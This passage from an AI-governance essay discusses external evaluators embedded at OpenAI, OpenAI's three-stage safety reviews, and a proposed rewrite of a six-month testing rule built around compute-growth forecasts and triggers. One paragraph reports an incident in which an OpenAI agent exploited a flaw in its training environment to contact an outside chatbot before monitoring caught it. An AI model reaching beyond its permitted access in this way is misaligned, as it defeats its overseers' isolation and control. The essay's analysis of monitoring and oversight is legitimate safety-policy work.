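| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
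| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

All four assessments concern how models behave now or how well OpenAI can detect bad behavior. The results may show that some of OpenAI's assumptions are false. But none of the evaluators has the job of asking how capable OpenAI expects its models to be in six months, or whether the safeguards for those models will be ready.

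The publication rules would make that question awkward anyway. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An evaluator can test a claim about a model by running the model, but managers' expectations for next spring may exist only in conversations and planning documents, so publishing them would depend much more on OpenAI's consent.

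Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Those claims could easily include forecasts, such as "No model will cross this threshold before the next round of tests." An evaluator could examine the evidence for the forecast beforehand, and anyone could see afterwards whether it had been right.

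### OpenAI's three stages

Two days after announcing the evaluators, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

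OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because, it says, it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates misuse across accounts.

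This arrangement needs fewer forecasts than a testing schedule does. OpenAI uses layers because it assumes that any one of them may fail, and monitoring now covers all use of frontier models in research, whatever the company thinks a model can do. That addresses OpenAI's mistake in July better than a more accurate prediction would have.

The reviews still happen when a model changes stage, but a model can improve a great deal within a stage. Reviewers decide whether the model is safe enough to move on now, and they don't have to estimate how long that judgment will hold.

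Safety cases could fill part of this gap. OpenAI describes them as comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries, and calls them an "aspirational north star". A company that has to make such an argument before continuing a training run must assume how capable the model will be when the run ends. If the company writes that assumption down, it becomes a dated forecast that can be checked against the finished model. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, and requiring a prediction of the model's abilities would be a small addition.

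### A six-month testing rule, rewritten

A developer can make an assumption visible in a few words, as in Anthropic's old rule that six months of improvements triggered a new round of tests. The version below uses the sixfold safety buffer from Anthropic's 2023 policy. The other figures are illustrative.

| Part | Original rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Test after six months of improvements | The same |
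| Assumption | Not stated | Effective compute, including improvements made after training, will grow less than sixfold in the seven months between one result and the next |
| Signpost | None | A monthly estimate shows threefold growth since the last test |
| Person responsible | An executive may order a test at any time | One executive, by name, must publish the estimate internally and start the response without seeking approval |
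| Response | None fixed in advance | Start testing within a week and finish within a month. Estimate growth weekly until then, and halt training at fivefold growth if the results are not ready |
| Expiry | None | After a year, the interval drops to three months unless the board renews the rule and publishes predicted and actual growth |

At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, the model would grow more than threefold by the end of the fourth month. The next monthly estimate would trigger a test, and the results would arrive when the model had grown about 4.7-fold, still inside the buffer. Under the original schedule, the model would have grown about eightfold by the time the results arrived.

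If progress ran at twice that pace, the early test alone wouldn't be enough. The signpost would appear after two months, but the model would have grown almost sevenfold by the time the results came in. With the weekly estimates, the developer would measure the faster pace without having to predict it, and would stop training at about 5.6-fold growth.

The sixfold buffer is also an assumption, and a second signpost could test it. Before each round, the testers would write down the range of scores they expected, and a result above that range would shorten the next interval. Anthropic already asked its testers for such forecasts informally, so the extra work would mostly be keeping the predictions and comparing them with the results.

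The expiry clause forces a review even if no signpost appears. Under most rules, an assumption stays in force when everyone is too busy to question it. With this clause, the stricter schedule would take effect if the board did nothing, so the people who wanted the longer interval would have to argue for it again.

### Would published forecasts help rivals?

A developer might object that its forecasts reveal how its research is going. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. A rival that learned of an approaching breakthrough might also speed up, which would make the race worse.

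The objection is much stronger for the evidence behind a forecast than for the forecast itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published dates for their biggest milestones, and companies that announce such dates to investors and governments can hardly argue that a date in a safety framework would reveal too much. Rivals would learn very little about a company's methods from a range such as "between three and nine months, with 80% confidence", and outsiders could still score its accuracy later.

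According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI released a record of its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, hoping to give developers a shared measure. If rivals used it too, each company would give up some secrecy but learn about the others. This would also help with competitor clauses that depend on evidence about rivals.

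Some details should stay private. A developer can give these to a regulator or an embedded evaluator, who could confirm that a forecast exists, that it has a date and that the company uses it in its safety schedule. The developer could then publish the forecast after the date had passed. That would be too late to warn anyone, but it would show whether the company's forecasts deserved trust. The forecasters would also know in advance that their forecasts would be published.

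### What if the trigger is wrong?

Any number fixed today may be wrong, as Anthropic feared when it abandoned its buffer. A badly chosen trigger can halt useful work needlessly or falsely reassure people until it is too late.

How accurate a trigger's measurement must be depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose, with invented figures, that missing a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, an extra month of testing would cause 2, and a long pause would cause 50. If either step would prevent the harm from a dangerous model, extra testing is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2%, but the pause needs a chance above 50%. A rough measurement is good enough to justify extra testing but not a long pause. An automatic trigger should therefore usually start a test or a review, and the rewritten rule halts training only when growth has nearly used up the buffer.

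Some dangers leave no time for a review. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI's current system automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that is a small drawback compared with letting an agent continue while people discuss it.

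Developers also need a way to correct a bad trigger. The executive in charge could tighten a trigger immediately, but loosening one would require the board's approval and a published reason. Karnofsky might see this as the same friction that delayed his rewrite by a year, but the rule would set a date for the debate and require a comparison of forecast and result, so nobody would have to attack a promise treated as sacred to start the debate.
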